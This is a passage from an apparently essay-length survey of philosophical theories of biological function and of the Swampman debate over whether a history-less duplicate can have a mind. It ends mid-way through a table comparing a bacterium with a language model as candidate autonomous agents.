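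This is awkward for Bigelow and Pargetter, because they also want hearts to have functions in a world that came into existence five minutes ago, where nothing has lived anywhere for long. They could instead treat a function as relative to whatever environment we name, so that a squirrel's zigzagging would have a function relative to a wood and none relative to a road. That version doesn't depend on history, but it gives up the idea that one of these environments sets the standard. There would then be no simple answer to whether the squirrel's escape behaviour is working as it should.

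The same thing happens inside the body. An organ's natural habitat is a healthy system of the kind usual for the species, and "healthy" seems to mean that the parts perform their functions. Even if we can define health another way, a ruined heart gives its bearer no propensity to survive, however healthy the rest of the body is. Bigelow and Pargetter could say that the function belongs to hearts in general, but they would then need to explain what makes the ruined organ a heart, and the obvious answer is its descent.

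The propensity account does best with new traits. In Sober's hot environment, a thick skin protects the first fly to have one and may save its life. Bigelow and Pargetter can say that the fly survives *because* the skin has a function. For Neander, the skin has no function until selection has favoured it, although it works exactly as the skins of the fly's descendants will.

However, some new benefits look like accidents. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that the heart's sound has helped people to survive since doctors began to listen to it, so their theory gives the sound the function of alerting doctors. They suggest excluding effects that would be there anyway. Every beating heart makes the sound whether or not anyone listens, so helping the patient does nothing to preserve the sound as a trait. This restriction is plausible, but it changes the theory. A trait's function now also depends on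 whether its help to the bearer affects the trait's persistence, as selectionists have claimed all along.

### How far back should we look?

Selected-effects theorists have trouble with traits that are no longer useful for what they evolved to do. Birds' wings evolved for flight, but emus have small wings and can't fly. If any past selection for an effect is enough to make that effect a trait's function, then the function of an emu's wings is flight, and every emu has defective wings.

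Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory of 1994 avoids this result by counting only recent selection. He defines functions as the dispositions or effects that explain why selection has recently maintained a trait. Flight does not explain why emus have kept their wings recently, so flight is not their function, and the wings are vestigial rather than defective. Penguins' flippers do have a function, because selection has continued to favour them for swimming. Paul Griffiths, who proposed a similar theory, suggested measuring "recent" by the time within which we would expect a trait to start to degenerate if it contributed nothing to fitness.

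The theory still applies to traits that every member of a species has. Harmful mutations keep arising, and selection maintains the trait by eliminating them. But there may be periods without such mutations, and then no selection occurs. Peter Schwartz's amendment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, lets a trait keep its function through such a period if it is still useful. Millikan finds a proposal along these lines sensible, although she would not apply it too strictly. For example, a baby that falls into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. Hardly any baby now needs this response, and she thinks we can simply say that it seldom performs its function.

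These changes bring the selected-effects account closer to its rival. With Schwartz's amendment, present usefulness partly determines whether a trait keeps its function, though past selection is still necessary for having one. Griffiths later went further, arguing that anatomists and physiologists need a forward-looking evolutionary perspective.

### Does selection do any work?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that even the improved theories get the order of explanation wrong. They describe natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others, but does not pump blood or build a body. Organisms must first do that work and produce more offspring than can survive, or there would be nothing to filter. Selection therefore presupposes functioning traits and can't be what makes them functional.

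They add that selected-effects theories fail to separate functions from incidental inherited features, such as the red colour of heart muscle. They acknowledge that this objection applies only to "bare" versions of the theory, which require only that a trait reproduces earlier ones with the same effect. Buller distinguishes strong etiological theories from weak ones by the role selection plays in their definitions. Neander's definition requires selection *for* an effect, so it excludes redness, which was not selected for.

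The point about filters applies to every version, but a selectionist can accept it because the theory doesn't require selection to do physical work. In Sober's toy, shaking and gravity move the balls, while the sieves explain why only small ones reach the bottom. Similarly, ancestral hearts did the pumping, and selection explains why animals with such hearts are the ones we find.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also see a vicious regress. They argue that a heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did, and those hearts had theirs because of still earlier ones, so we never reach the source. The regress would be vicious if the earlier effects had to be functions already, but Neander's definition requires only that they added to fitness, so the series can begin with an effect that was not yet a function.

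Their remaining complaint is harder to answer. If selection keeps a trait because of its benefit, why not call that benefit the function? The selectionist's best reply is that benefits can be accidental, as when a nose holds up glasses, but this is less convincing for the first thick-skinned fly.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose to identify functions by the work an organism does, moment by moment, against its tendency to break down, rather than by selection. For example, a mammal loses heat through its skin, and part of its metabolism has the function of replacing that heat. On this account, the new skin has a function at once, without needing a history. But a stopped heart does no work, so it is hard to see how their measure could show that pumping is still its function.

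The accounts compare as follows on four test cases. The modern-history theory agrees with the older selected-effects theories, except that it counts only recent pumping.

| Account | Accident: the heart's sound | Presence: why hearts are here | Malfunction: a ruined heart | New trait: the first thick skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role (Cummins) | Has a function in diagnosis, none in circulation | Not explained | Lacks the function | Has a function if it helps to explain a capacity |
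| Selected-effects (Millikan, Neander) | No function | Explained by past pumping | Has the function and fails | No function yet |
| Propensity (Bigelow and Pargetter) | Has a function, unless the theory excludes automatic by-products | Explained only by the propensities of earlier hearts | Lacks the function, unless it counts as a heart by descent | Has a function at once |

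## 1987 to 2025: whether a duplicate with no past has a mind

The first thick-skinned fly has a new trait but descends from a long line of flies. To see how much history matters, philosophers have imagined whole creatures that have none. In the paper that contains the leaking hose example, Boorse imagined discovering that lions had sprung into existence in one freak leap. He thought we would still say what their organs are for, and would conclude that chance had once produced an intricate functional organisation. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, quotes the passage as an anticipation of the best-known case of this kind.

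Another forerunner appears in Millikan's 1984 book, where she imagined randomly moving molecules forming your exact physical double. She concluded that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears because its evolutionary history would be wrong.

Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) gave the case its name. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson thinks there is one. Swampman can't recognise anybody because he has never met anybody, and Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

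In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan explains that she was concerned more with the duplicate's missing evolutionary history, while Davidson was concerned with its missing personal history, in which someone learns words and gets to know things. Davidson adds that an accidental creature could come to think after enough time dealing with the world.

### Four claims that can't all be true

Davidson and Millikan both denied that the duplicate thinks, but other philosophers find this incredible and use Swampman as an objection to historical theories. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, shows the objection's appeal by imagining that we ask Swampman whether he should keep prowling swamps for a stable wage or risk becoming a philosopher. He will weigh the pay and the job market and give as thoughtful an answer as Davidson would. It is hard to describe this without saying that he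 is thinking.

The conflict involves four claims:

1. Swampman has thoughts.
2. Nothing has thoughts unless some of its parts or states have functions.
3. Nothing has functions without a suitable history.
4. Swampman has no such history.

Any three of these four claims imply that the remaining one is false. Millikan rejects the first. A philosopher who doesn't explain minds by functions can reject the second. Boorse would reject the third, as would Bigelow and Pargetter, who attribute functions to the hearts in their five-minute-old world. Lalor thinks the fourth stops being true almost immediately.

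The same conflict arises for basic minds. Lightning could also assemble a frog that flicks its tongue at flies and sometimes at specks. If snapping at a speck is a mistake only because of what the mechanism did for earlier frogs, then this frog never makes that mistake, because it has no ancestors.

### Resembling us for no good reason

Neander points out that biologists would not count Swampman as a human being, because they define species by descent. Millikan agrees, but she asks why anything should depend on how biologists use a word. She uses the idea of a real kind to argue that the dispute is about more than words.

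A real kind is a group about which we can make reliable generalisations "not accidentally but for good reason". A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Samples of gold, by contrast, are alike because of their inner constitution.

Davidson and Swampman share an inner constitution, so Millikan allows that they form a tiny real kind of their own. From Swampman we could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent. You and Davidson belong to another real kind, *Homo sapiens*, because of your common descent, but it doesn't follow that you and Swampman share a kind. Millikan accepts the inference that since humans generally salivate, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. But she says that the conclusion follows only by logic, from the way we set up the case. No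 empirical connection links Swampman's reflexes to those of humans in general. We also can't group him with other possible swamp people, because possible swamp creatures shade into one another, molecule by molecule, all the way to starfish and the Eiffel Tower.

This is a good argument that human psychology doesn't cover Swampman, but thinking might be a broader kind than humanity. Eyes have evolved separately many times, and we can still generalise about how their lenses focus light. Millikan replies that if we define thought by what it does, without tying it to a species, nothing empirical will follow from the definition. That seems too strong, given how much we can say about lenses.

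She also argues that Swampman's brain has no proper function, so if it would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Nothing determines whether he uses his brain correctly, so she concludes that he can't think truly or falsely, and therefore doesn't think at all.

Millikan questions whether Swampman's dispositions could supply the missing standard. Suppose he greets his wife's sister Elise in the garden as if she were his wife. We could call this a mistake because he would usually respond this way to his wife and not to Elise, but Millikan asks which circumstances "usually" covers. His wife might wear a disguise designed to fool him, or a woman in Australia might look just like her. For an ordinary person, we can consider the conditions in which he learned to recognise his wife, but Swampman never learned to recognise anyone.

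The difficulty is serious for thoughts about particular people, but less so for simpler states. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends a historical theory but finds it odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he stands in, or the attractions of the dry bank. He also describes a history-free theory that would allow Swampman such representations. On this theory, a desire is for whatever outcome typically results from it and ends it, and a belief is true in the circumstances where acting on it satisfies desires. If reaching the bank ends Swampman's desire, a state that sends him into deeper water counts as mistaken. The word "typically" raises Millikan's question again, but the theory at least provides a standard without referring to the past.

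### Water and H₂O

Historical theorists often extend Millikan's comparison with water from functions to beliefs. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and we can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes the same, which philosophers call XYZ, without casting doubt on that discovery. Neander and Papineau think the role of selection in belief is a discovery of the same sort, so an imaginary thinker without a history is no objection to it either.

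In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau says a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him reconsider this reply. Sundt-Ohlsen asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople if they have no thoughts. Papineau's first answer was that they might still be conscious. But most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people seems worse partly because people make plans and form relationships, which Swamppeople could not do if they represented nothing.

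Papineau distinguishes the role that beliefs play from the states that fill it, and he thinks we care about the role. A thirsty traveller in an alien desert would gladly drink XYZ, but this doesn't cast doubt on the claim that the water on Earth is H₂O. In the same way, we can care about imaginary Swamppeople while holding that selected states fill the role of belief in the actual world. Papineau admits that if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, it would be false that selected states fill the role.

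This version of teleosemantics doesn't have to deny that Swampman thinks, because it is a theory about what beliefs are like in the actual world. But this makes the theory much weaker, because if a state without a history could be a belief in some other possible world, then having a history is not part of what makes something a belief. The theory could also be refuted if something with beliefs but no history came to exist, perhaps a network that was made by chance or copied. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that critics don't need to wait for such a case, and offers a version of the objection that relies only on real organisms.

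Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that a history of selection doesn't explain what a belief does now in the way that water's composition explains how water behaves. Swampman's states do the same things without such a history. Papineau replied in a 2022 paper that the role of a kind's essence is instead to explain why certain features keep occurring together. For example, swallows, bats and dragonflies all catch insects in flight, and they share acute senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks. Similar selective pressures produced these features repeatedly, without inheritance from a common ancestor. Papineau thinks representation is a kind of this sort, because many animals have separately evolved inner states that stand in for outside conditions, respond to varied stimuli and improve with learning. He now says that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

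This fills the gap in Millikan's argument by describing a kind that extends beyond one species and still has a historical basis. However, Papineau also holds that something is an aerial insectivore only if such selective pressures have shaped it. On his view, a swallow assembled by lightning would not be one, even if it lived on midges it caught in the air. Selective pressures may explain why the features so often occur together without being what makes each animal an aerial insectivore.

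### A car that a whirlwind built

Fred Dretske replied to the objection in 1996 with a similar case about a car. As *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes it, a whirlwind happens to assemble a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. The duplicate has a part just like the Toyota's fuel gauge, but this part doesn't have the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. Dretske expects us to agree that it therefore doesn't represent the fuel level, and he asks us to say the same about the states in Swampman's brain.

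*Teleosemantics and Swampman* also explains why we are tempted to disagree. Davidson's brain contains a model of his house, which the house helped to produce. Swampman's brain contains the same structure by luck, just as a rock a hiker picks up might match the layout of the house. The hiker could use the rock to work out where a room is, although the rock doesn't represent anything. Similarly, we can assign contents to Swampman's states for convenience wherever they fit his surroundings. But if one of his states fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing determines which trees it is about, whereas in Davidson's case we can ask which trees produced it.

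The judgement about the gauge is plausible, but it may depend on a difference between gauges and brains. A fuel gauge informs a driver, and the whirlwind's car has no driver. If somebody began to drive the car and relied on the needle, the gauge would arguably acquire its function straight away, much as Cummins's fallen block came to tell the time. The rock also needs a hiker to consult it. Swampman's states guide his own behaviour from the start, so he doesn't need anyone else to use them.

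### Learning within a single act

Lalor accepts that functions need a history, and he supports this view with an example. He has a heart attack just as a swamp double of him appears, clutching its chest in the same way. Something is wrong with Lalor, but he thinks nothing is wrong with the double, because its heart was never supposed to do anything.

But he also thinks that the double can get a history very quickly. What matters, in his view, is that a structure persists for a suitable causal reason. Evolution supplies such reasons over generations and learning supplies them within a life, so Lalor asks why a single act couldn't supply them too. In another of his examples, a healthy double appears while he is about to shoo away a fly:

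1. At the first moment, the double's states are not about anything.
2. The double's hand begins to move, as Lalor's does.
3. If there is a fly near the double, its eyes follow the fly and its hand keeps moving. If there isn't, the hand stops.

When there is a fly, feedback from it reinforces the states that control the hand, and Lalor concludes that those states are now about the fly. The double gains other contents one at a time. When the edges of a tree come into focus, it can represent edges. It might come to think about beeches by asking a passer-by where to find one. Lalor rejects the idea that simply settling on Earth would give the double all his thoughts at once, because it could then think about the politician Pat Buchanan without ever having heard of him.

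Neander argued that Swampman could only "replica-learn", since he has no evolved capacity for learning. Lalor replies that a replica of learning would depend on luck, whereas Swampman's states persist because they fit the world. Getting something right the first time still counts as doing it, as when someone rides a bicycle successfully at the first attempt.

Lalor's requirement resembles the first clause of Wright's definition and faces the same objection, since the break in Boorse's hose also persists because of its effects. Lalor can answer that a suitable process has to bring a creature into harmony with its surroundings, but he then needs to explain why continuing to wave at the fly is a success rather than just something the fly causes. An evolved learning mechanism could settle this in an ordinary animal, but the double doesn't have one. Theories that let learning create functions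 without help from evolution, such as Shea's, face a similar question. Lalor's view also implies that the double has no thoughts at the first moment, when it is physically identical to someone who has them.

### Two laboratories

Richmond agrees with Millikan that Swampman is not a counterexample to teleosemantics. To use him as one, we would first have to show that his states really are representations. It isn't enough that scientists would explain him in terms of representations, because they also model traffic as a fluid, which it isn't. Richmond proposes using Swampman instead to find out what explanations in cognitive science depend on.

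His model is the ablation study, in which researchers see what an animal or a person can still do without a particular part of the brain. For example, damage to one region at the side and back of the brain can make it hard for people to recognise objects but leave them able to reach for and grasp them. Neuroscientists infer that healthy people use this region to recognise objects and not to grasp them. By the same reasoning, if a frog still snaps when researchers replace a fly with a small piece of moving cardboard, they conclude that the frog wasn't relying on the features that the cardboard lacks.

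Richmond removes selection history from an explanation in the same way:

1. Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory. Swampman has a shower, puts on clean clothes and goes to another. Neither team knows which of the two it has.
2. Each team measures response times, records brain activity and models how its subject remembers things and finds his way around.
3. The subjects are physically alike, so the two sets of models predict behaviour equally well, reveal as much about the brain and are equally useful in medicine.
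4. Only Davidson has a selection history, so the success of these explanations doesn't rely on one.
5. If we should define a scientific kind by its role in explanation, as teleosemanticists believe, we should not define representation by selection history.

An ablation study can mislead if another part of the brain takes over the work of the missing one. Richmond therefore asks whether anything could make up for the missing history in Swampman's laboratory, such as extra modelling assumptions. He finds no plausible candidate, and the team wouldn't know there was anything to make up for.

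The real-kinds reply doesn't affect this argument, because it doesn't depend on Swampman belonging to the same kind as us. Nobody rejects the frog experiments just because cardboard isn't a kind of fly, since the experiments depend on whether the frog responds to both in the same way. Richmond thinks the two teams would likewise explain their subjects in the same way.

Some teleosemanticists would say that Swampman has a selection history by the time he reaches the laboratory, because he has learned a little that morning. Richmond replies that Swampman could be sent there sooner, since the argument doesn't depend on the delay. He adds that these theorists usually think evolution matters too. If a few minutes of learning can support the explanations as well as millions of years of evolution can, the theorists have to say what evolution contributes.

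The blinding ensures that the teams would write the same reports, but the reports might not be equally true. Two doctors examining Lalor and his double during the heart attack would both write that the heart was failing, and on Lalor's view only one of them would be right. If "misrepresents" means that a state fails to do what it is supposed to do, one of the teams in Richmond's laboratories could be wrong in the same way. Richmond would answer that the explanations still succeed equally well, and he challenges teleosemanticists to name an actual goal of such explanations that Swampman's team would fail to reach.

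Papineau's clustering is probably the best candidate. Two teams that each study one subject can't discover why the features of representation occur together in so many species. But Richmond doubts that the purpose of representational explanation is to generalise as widely as possible, and he treats how a brain evolved as a separate question. Papineau grants that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. How a particular system works seems more relevant to whether it has a mind than why systems like it are common.

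Richmond's argument is about explanation in cognitive science, and he doesn't conclude that Swampman has a mind. He sets aside philosophers who are interested only in a deeper, non-scientific notion of representation. He also sets aside theories that base representation on functions that don't depend on history, so he neither supports nor rejects the propensity account.

Catching prey is one of the abilities that Richmond discusses. If one team studied an ordinary frog and another studied a swamp frog, a duplicate with no past, both would find that the same pieces of cardboard set off the same snaps, and both would say that the cardboard had fooled their frog. For this to be true of the swamp frog, something about its present condition must make food its target, rather than small moving things in general. Showing that the teams can do without selection history doesn't establish what that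 something is.

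## 1988 to 2026: functions from learning, retention and self-maintenance

A swamp frog has no ancestors, so past selection can't make food the target of its tongue. Cummins's theory doesn't single out food either, because the frog is as capable of catching specks as of catching flies. Since the late 1980s philosophers have developed several intermediate theories. In some, a function still depends on history, but that history can be as short as a week of learning, or one nerve connection outlasting another. In others, the standard is what a living system needs now to keep itself going. If the latter are right, food could be the swamp frog's target because the frog will starve without it.

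### What a jay learns from a monarch

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske tried to show how the meaning of an inner state could help explain what an animal does. He starts with indication. Tracks in the snow indicate that a deer has passed if only deer make such tracks in those woods. Indication can't be wrong. If a neighbour's goat leaves the same tracks, they indicate only that a deer or a goat has passed. Dretske thinks a state can misrepresent something only if the state has the *function* of indicating that thing.

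One of his examples is a blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which can be poisonous:

1. When the jay sees the monarch, its brain goes into a certain state.
2. The jay eats the butterfly and vomits.
3. This experience changes the jay's brain, so that the same state now makes it leave such butterflies alone.
4. The state gained this control over behaviour because of what it indicates, so indicating it is now the state's function.

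If the jay later ignores a harmless butterfly with similar markings, the state has failed to do its job.

Dretske distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from what explains why the trigger has that effect. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat, but the electrician's wiring explains why the thermostat turns on the heating rather than opening the garage door. In the jay, learning explains why the trigger has its effect. Dretske thinks evolution can't explain this for an individual animal. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, because moths that did so survived. This explains why there are such moths, but he thinks only a moth's genes and development explain why its own hearing controls its wings. Learning avoids this problem because it changes the individual whose behaviour we want to explain.

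The account is less definite about what the jay's state is for. If harmless lookalikes were common while the jay was learning, the state indicated only a pattern of orange and black, not monarchs, so the jay makes no error when it avoids a lookalike. We could say instead that the state is for indicating what made the jay sick. But then we have to explain why sickness sets the standard rather than some other result of eating a butterfly, and the obvious explanation is that evolution made jays learn from sickness.

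### Synapses, and rocks on a beach

Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, points out that one area of the visual system helps people read and parts of the temporal lobe help them play Tetris, although evolution can't have selected these areas for those tasks. Millikan could say these areas have derived functions, because evolved mechanisms produce them. Garson thinks they can also have functions of their own, because a kind of selection takes place inside the brain.

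Garson's generalised selected-effects theory, which he defended in 2017, gives a trait a function if something the trait does has made it spread more than its rivals in a population, or simply last longer than they did. Garson calls the second case "differential retention". Synapses, the connections through which nerve cells affect other cells, are an example. In newborn mammals, several nerve cells usually connect to each muscle fibre, and all but one later withdraw. Synapses don't have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, so they can have functions under this theory. Trial-and-error learning can also meet the theory's condition. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings the father more reliably than a softer one, and so comes to use the piercing cry, then attracting the father is a function of that cry.

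Garson distinguishes this kind of selection from "neural construction", in which activity prompts the brain to form new connections without selecting among existing rivals. On his account, two brains could have the same wiring and do the same work, but only connections kept through selection would have new functions. Anyone who shares Richmond's doubts about selection history will consider this difference irrelevant to how either brain works.

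A more familiar objection is that retention also happens outside living things. Soft rocks on a beach wear away faster than hard ones, until only hard ones remain. These rocks have lasted because they are hard, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting erosion, or that a rock malfunctions when it crumbles. Garson replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. How fast one rock erodes does not affect the others.

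Critics then changed the example. Neander imagined a pile of rocks that waves rub together, so that the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas members of a population interact with many others. Conley imagined the rocks in a tumbler, and Schulte imagined them rolling down a mountain and smashing into one another. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson concedes that his earlier conditions don't exclude these cases.

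Pierrick Bourrat suggests we might let rocks have functions and ignore those functions. Garson replies that a definition of function should roughly match what biologists ascribe functions to. Conley would go back to requiring reproduction and use derived functions to account for synapses, and Roloff also thinks derived functions can account for new traits that appear within a lifetime. But requiring reproduction doesn't remove the problem, because clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and a machine that happened to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones would favour smoothness.

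Schulte proposes that the members of a population must compete. When two hungry mice run for the same pellet, the faster one harms the slower one by doing what benefits itself, whereas a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. Garson thinks this is close, but points out that an animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it harms others without competing with them. He also wants to include cooperation. His revised definition requires the members to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource in ways that help or hinder the others' use of it.

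Synapses can meet this condition if they compete for a limited supply of growth factors, but the condition may also assign functions to things that lack them. Several candles burning in a sealed jar draw on the same oxygen, and the flame that stays hottest may outlast the rest. By the new definition, keeping itself hot would seem to be that flame's function, although Garson lists candle flames among the things that have none. He could deny that a flame "uses" oxygen in the relevant sense, but he would then have to explain "use" without mentioning functions. It is also unclear whether the weights of a neural network, which gradient descent adjusts together, share a resource in his sense.

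Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's theory can give one item conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, while a drug user's own learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts this result and points out that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, because selection among groups can favour one effect and selection among individuals the opposite. This is a fair reply, but we still can't say whether the drug user's reward system is working properly until we choose whether to judge it by its evolutionary history or by the user's learning.

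### Reaching the bird feeder

Hard rocks last, but they don't pursue anything. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea uses a difference of this kind to define what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if:

- the system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances; and
- either some process has stabilised the system's production of the outcome, or somebody designed the system to produce it.

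Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise an outcome. Natural selection may have favoured systems that produced it, the outcome may have helped the individual to survive, or the individual may have learned to produce it from feedback.

A squirrel might get to a bird feeder by climbing the pole, jumping from a branch or hanging from the gutter. If the seeds have rewarded its earlier attempts or kept it alive, getting to the feeder is one of its task functions. A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but reaching the bottom is not a task function because no benefit from being there has stabilised this outcome.

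Because survival counts as a stabilising process, the history can be very short. Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing when he first appears, but thinks he can start to represent things once the outcomes of his behaviour have helped him survive. Similarly, a swamp frog would only need to catch some flies and live on them. This improves on Lalor's double, whose hand keeps moving while there is a fly, because survival gives us a reason to count catching the fly as a success.

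Garson warns that a theory that explains mental representation by functions becomes circular if those functions depend on mental states. A designer's intentions are mental states, so they can't help explain what it is to have a mind, though they can explain why a chess program is supposed to win.

Shea's first condition also shows that a historical theory can include present dispositions. In *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024), Hundertmark and van den Bos combine history and dispositions more directly by defining functions as *selected dispositions*. On their account, a trait is dysfunctional if it lacks a disposition it was selected for. Because a trait can have a disposition to varying degrees, dysfunction also comes in degrees.

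### A body that keeps its parts going

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno made a bigger break with evolutionary history in 2009. On their organisational account, functions come from a cycle that is going on in the organism now. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the rest of the body alive, and the body in turn nourishes and repairs the heart. An item has a function if:

1. it helps to maintain the organisation of a system;
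2. that organisation helps to produce or maintain the item; and
3. the system contains different parts that contribute in different ways.

Theorists call this mutual dependence "organizational closure" (Dong and Piccinini, *Rethinking Biological Functions*). The third condition excludes things like a candle flame. The flame keeps itself burning, because its heat melts the wax and draws in the air it needs, but it doesn't have separate parts with separate jobs.

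The account explains why a heart is present without mentioning ancestors, since today's heart is still there partly because it pumped yesterday. Mossio and his colleagues therefore claim to unite the etiological and dispositional approaches. The only history their account requires is the time the cycle takes. A swamp frog's heart would have a function once the frog's body had begun to maintain it, or from the first moment if a readiness to complete the cycle is enough.

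This also supplies a standard for the swamp frog's tongue. Food helps maintain the frog, including the nerves and muscles that catch the food. When the frog snaps at a speck, which doesn't help maintain it, the mechanism fails to make its usual contribution, whatever happened to earlier frogs. By this standard, the target is food rather than flies specifically, but a basic mind doesn't need to represent its target as a fly.

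In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base malfunction on what the other parts of a system presuppose. They say that the heart is supposed to pump, and to pump at a suitable rate, because the liver, lungs and veins depend on this for their own maintenance. What counts as suitable changes with the state of the rest of the body. Someone who has been holding their breath, for example, needs to breathe faster than usual. A feeble heart therefore falls short of a present standard, even if no other heart has ever existed.

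A heart that has stopped for good is a harder case. Suppose surgeons connect the patient to a machine that takes over the pumping. The other organs still need something to pump, but that need doesn't establish that the heart, rather than the machine, ought to do it. The natural answer is that the heart ought to pump because it is a heart, but this requires a way of sorting organs into types, such as Neander's.

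Some functions don't maintain the individual. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually tears out of her body and kills her. The sting protects the colony, so an organisational theorist could treat the colony as the self-maintaining system. But the theorist has to say when to judge a part's function by the needs of the organism and when by those of a larger group.

### What counts as a goal?

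Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini avoid this difficulty by recognising more goals. On their 2017 goal-contribution account, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to the goals of organisms. Dong and Piccinini list four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The bee's sting serves the last. Requiring the contribution to be regular excludes flukes. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, headaches don't gain the function of protecting people from bombs.

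Because the account doesn't require a history, a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar has a function immediately. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi reply in *Selection is Inescapable* that new traits are usually modified versions of old ones and inherit their functions. The earliest eyes only detected light. When a fold in the light-sensitive area first let an animal tell where the light was coming from, this was a lucky side effect, and it became a function after selection favoured it. They think a trait that appeared from nowhere, as in the *X-Men* comics, would have nothing it was supposed to do.

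In *Rethinking Functions* (December 2024), Dong and Piccinini answered with the example of a bacterium that acquires an antibiotic resistance gene from another bacterium. They say the gene's function doesn't depend on how the recipient got it. But Hundertmark notes that the gene may already have been selected in other bacteria, so it can have a function under both theories.

The dispute about malfunction is more revealing. The selectionists raise the same problem that an epidemic of leaking hearts poses for a statistical standard. If a pneumonia pandemic stopped most lungs from supplying oxygen, lungs would seem to lose their function just when we most want to say that they are failing. Dong and Piccinini reply that we should look at what lungs do *when they do contribute*. They compare this with sperm. Hardly any sperm ever fertilises an egg, but

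P(a sperm fertilises an egg | it contributes to reproduction)

is very high. Similarly, if a lung is helping its owner to survive, it is almost certainly doing so by supplying oxygen.

Hundertmark asks whether any lung must actually supply oxygen for this to be the function of lungs. If none has to, the account would give organs functions they could never perform. A womb, for example, would have the function of releasing eggs because doing so would help its owner reproduce. If some lungs do have to supply oxygen, a bad enough pandemic would still abolish the function. Dong and Piccinini could exclude the womb by citing their remark that functions persist as long as the underlying capacity does. But then a lung scarred beyond repair has no function either, unless it gets one from healthy lungs. If no healthy lungs are left, it would have to get its function from past ones.

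They also suggest that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection *could* act on it. Hundertmark takes this to show that selection is inescapable. This is only partly right, because something that could be selected need not have been. Even on its first day, the swamp frog's tongue could have the function of catching food.

### An infant looks in the wrong place

Animals also do many things that have little to do with staying alive, so Barandiaran and Rama look for a standard in behaviour itself. They compare a habit to a river, which deepens its bed and so channels more water. Acting on a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But many habits that depend on one another form an organisation, and an action can help maintain this organisation or can damage it.

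Within such an organisation, a goal is a kind of attractor, meaning a state towards which a system tends, as a ball tends towards the bottom of a valley. This can't be the whole story. If whatever state a system ended up in were its goal, it could never fail, and the main goal of every animal would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore add conditions about how the behaviour unfolds:

- It takes shape in relation to the goal from the start.
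- The animal can compensate for disturbances and find another way round an obstacle.
- After a success, the animal moves on to something else.
- After a failure, it tries again, changes its method or gives up and pursues a different goal.

A faulty washing machine that repeats the same programme forever fails this test because the result of one cycle does not affect the next.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants make at about eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A again. The mistake is more likely the more often the infant has found the toy at A. Barandiaran and Rama explain it as a lack of coordination between the practised reach and the goal of getting the toy,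 which doesn't require the infant to believe falsely that the toy is at A. Practice made the habit strong, but the conflict between the reach and the goal exists now, so a duplicate infant with the same habits would show it too.

This standard requires more than helping the agent to survive. Suppose a frog kept snapping at specks without ever changing its behaviour as a result. Its tongue would still help it to survive when flies came along, so on the organisational account the snaps at specks would be failures. But its behaviour would be more like the washing machine's than the infant's, and it is doubtful whether catching food would be the frog's own goal. Anyone who credits such a frog with a basic mind, as radical enactivists do, would have to accept the weaker standard of survival.

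### Machines that don't maintain themselves

Automatic headlights don't produce or repair their own sensors, so on the organisational account their parts have no functions. The goal-contribution account does give them functions, because lighting the road serves the driver's goals. In *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini presents it as an advantage that his account covers both organisms and artefacts, and so supports comparisons between nervous systems and computers. But nothing is at stake for the headlights if they fail, even though the driver may have an accident. Barandiaran and Rama make a similar point about a robot that halts after finishing a task, which an observer may call a success but which makes no difference to the robot.

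In *Transforming Agency* (2024, revised March 2026), Barandiaran and Almendros apply this way of thinking to large language models. They require an autonomous agent to meet three conditions, and they think a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself | Builds its own membrane and metabolic machinery | Depends on people and hardware to keep it in existence |
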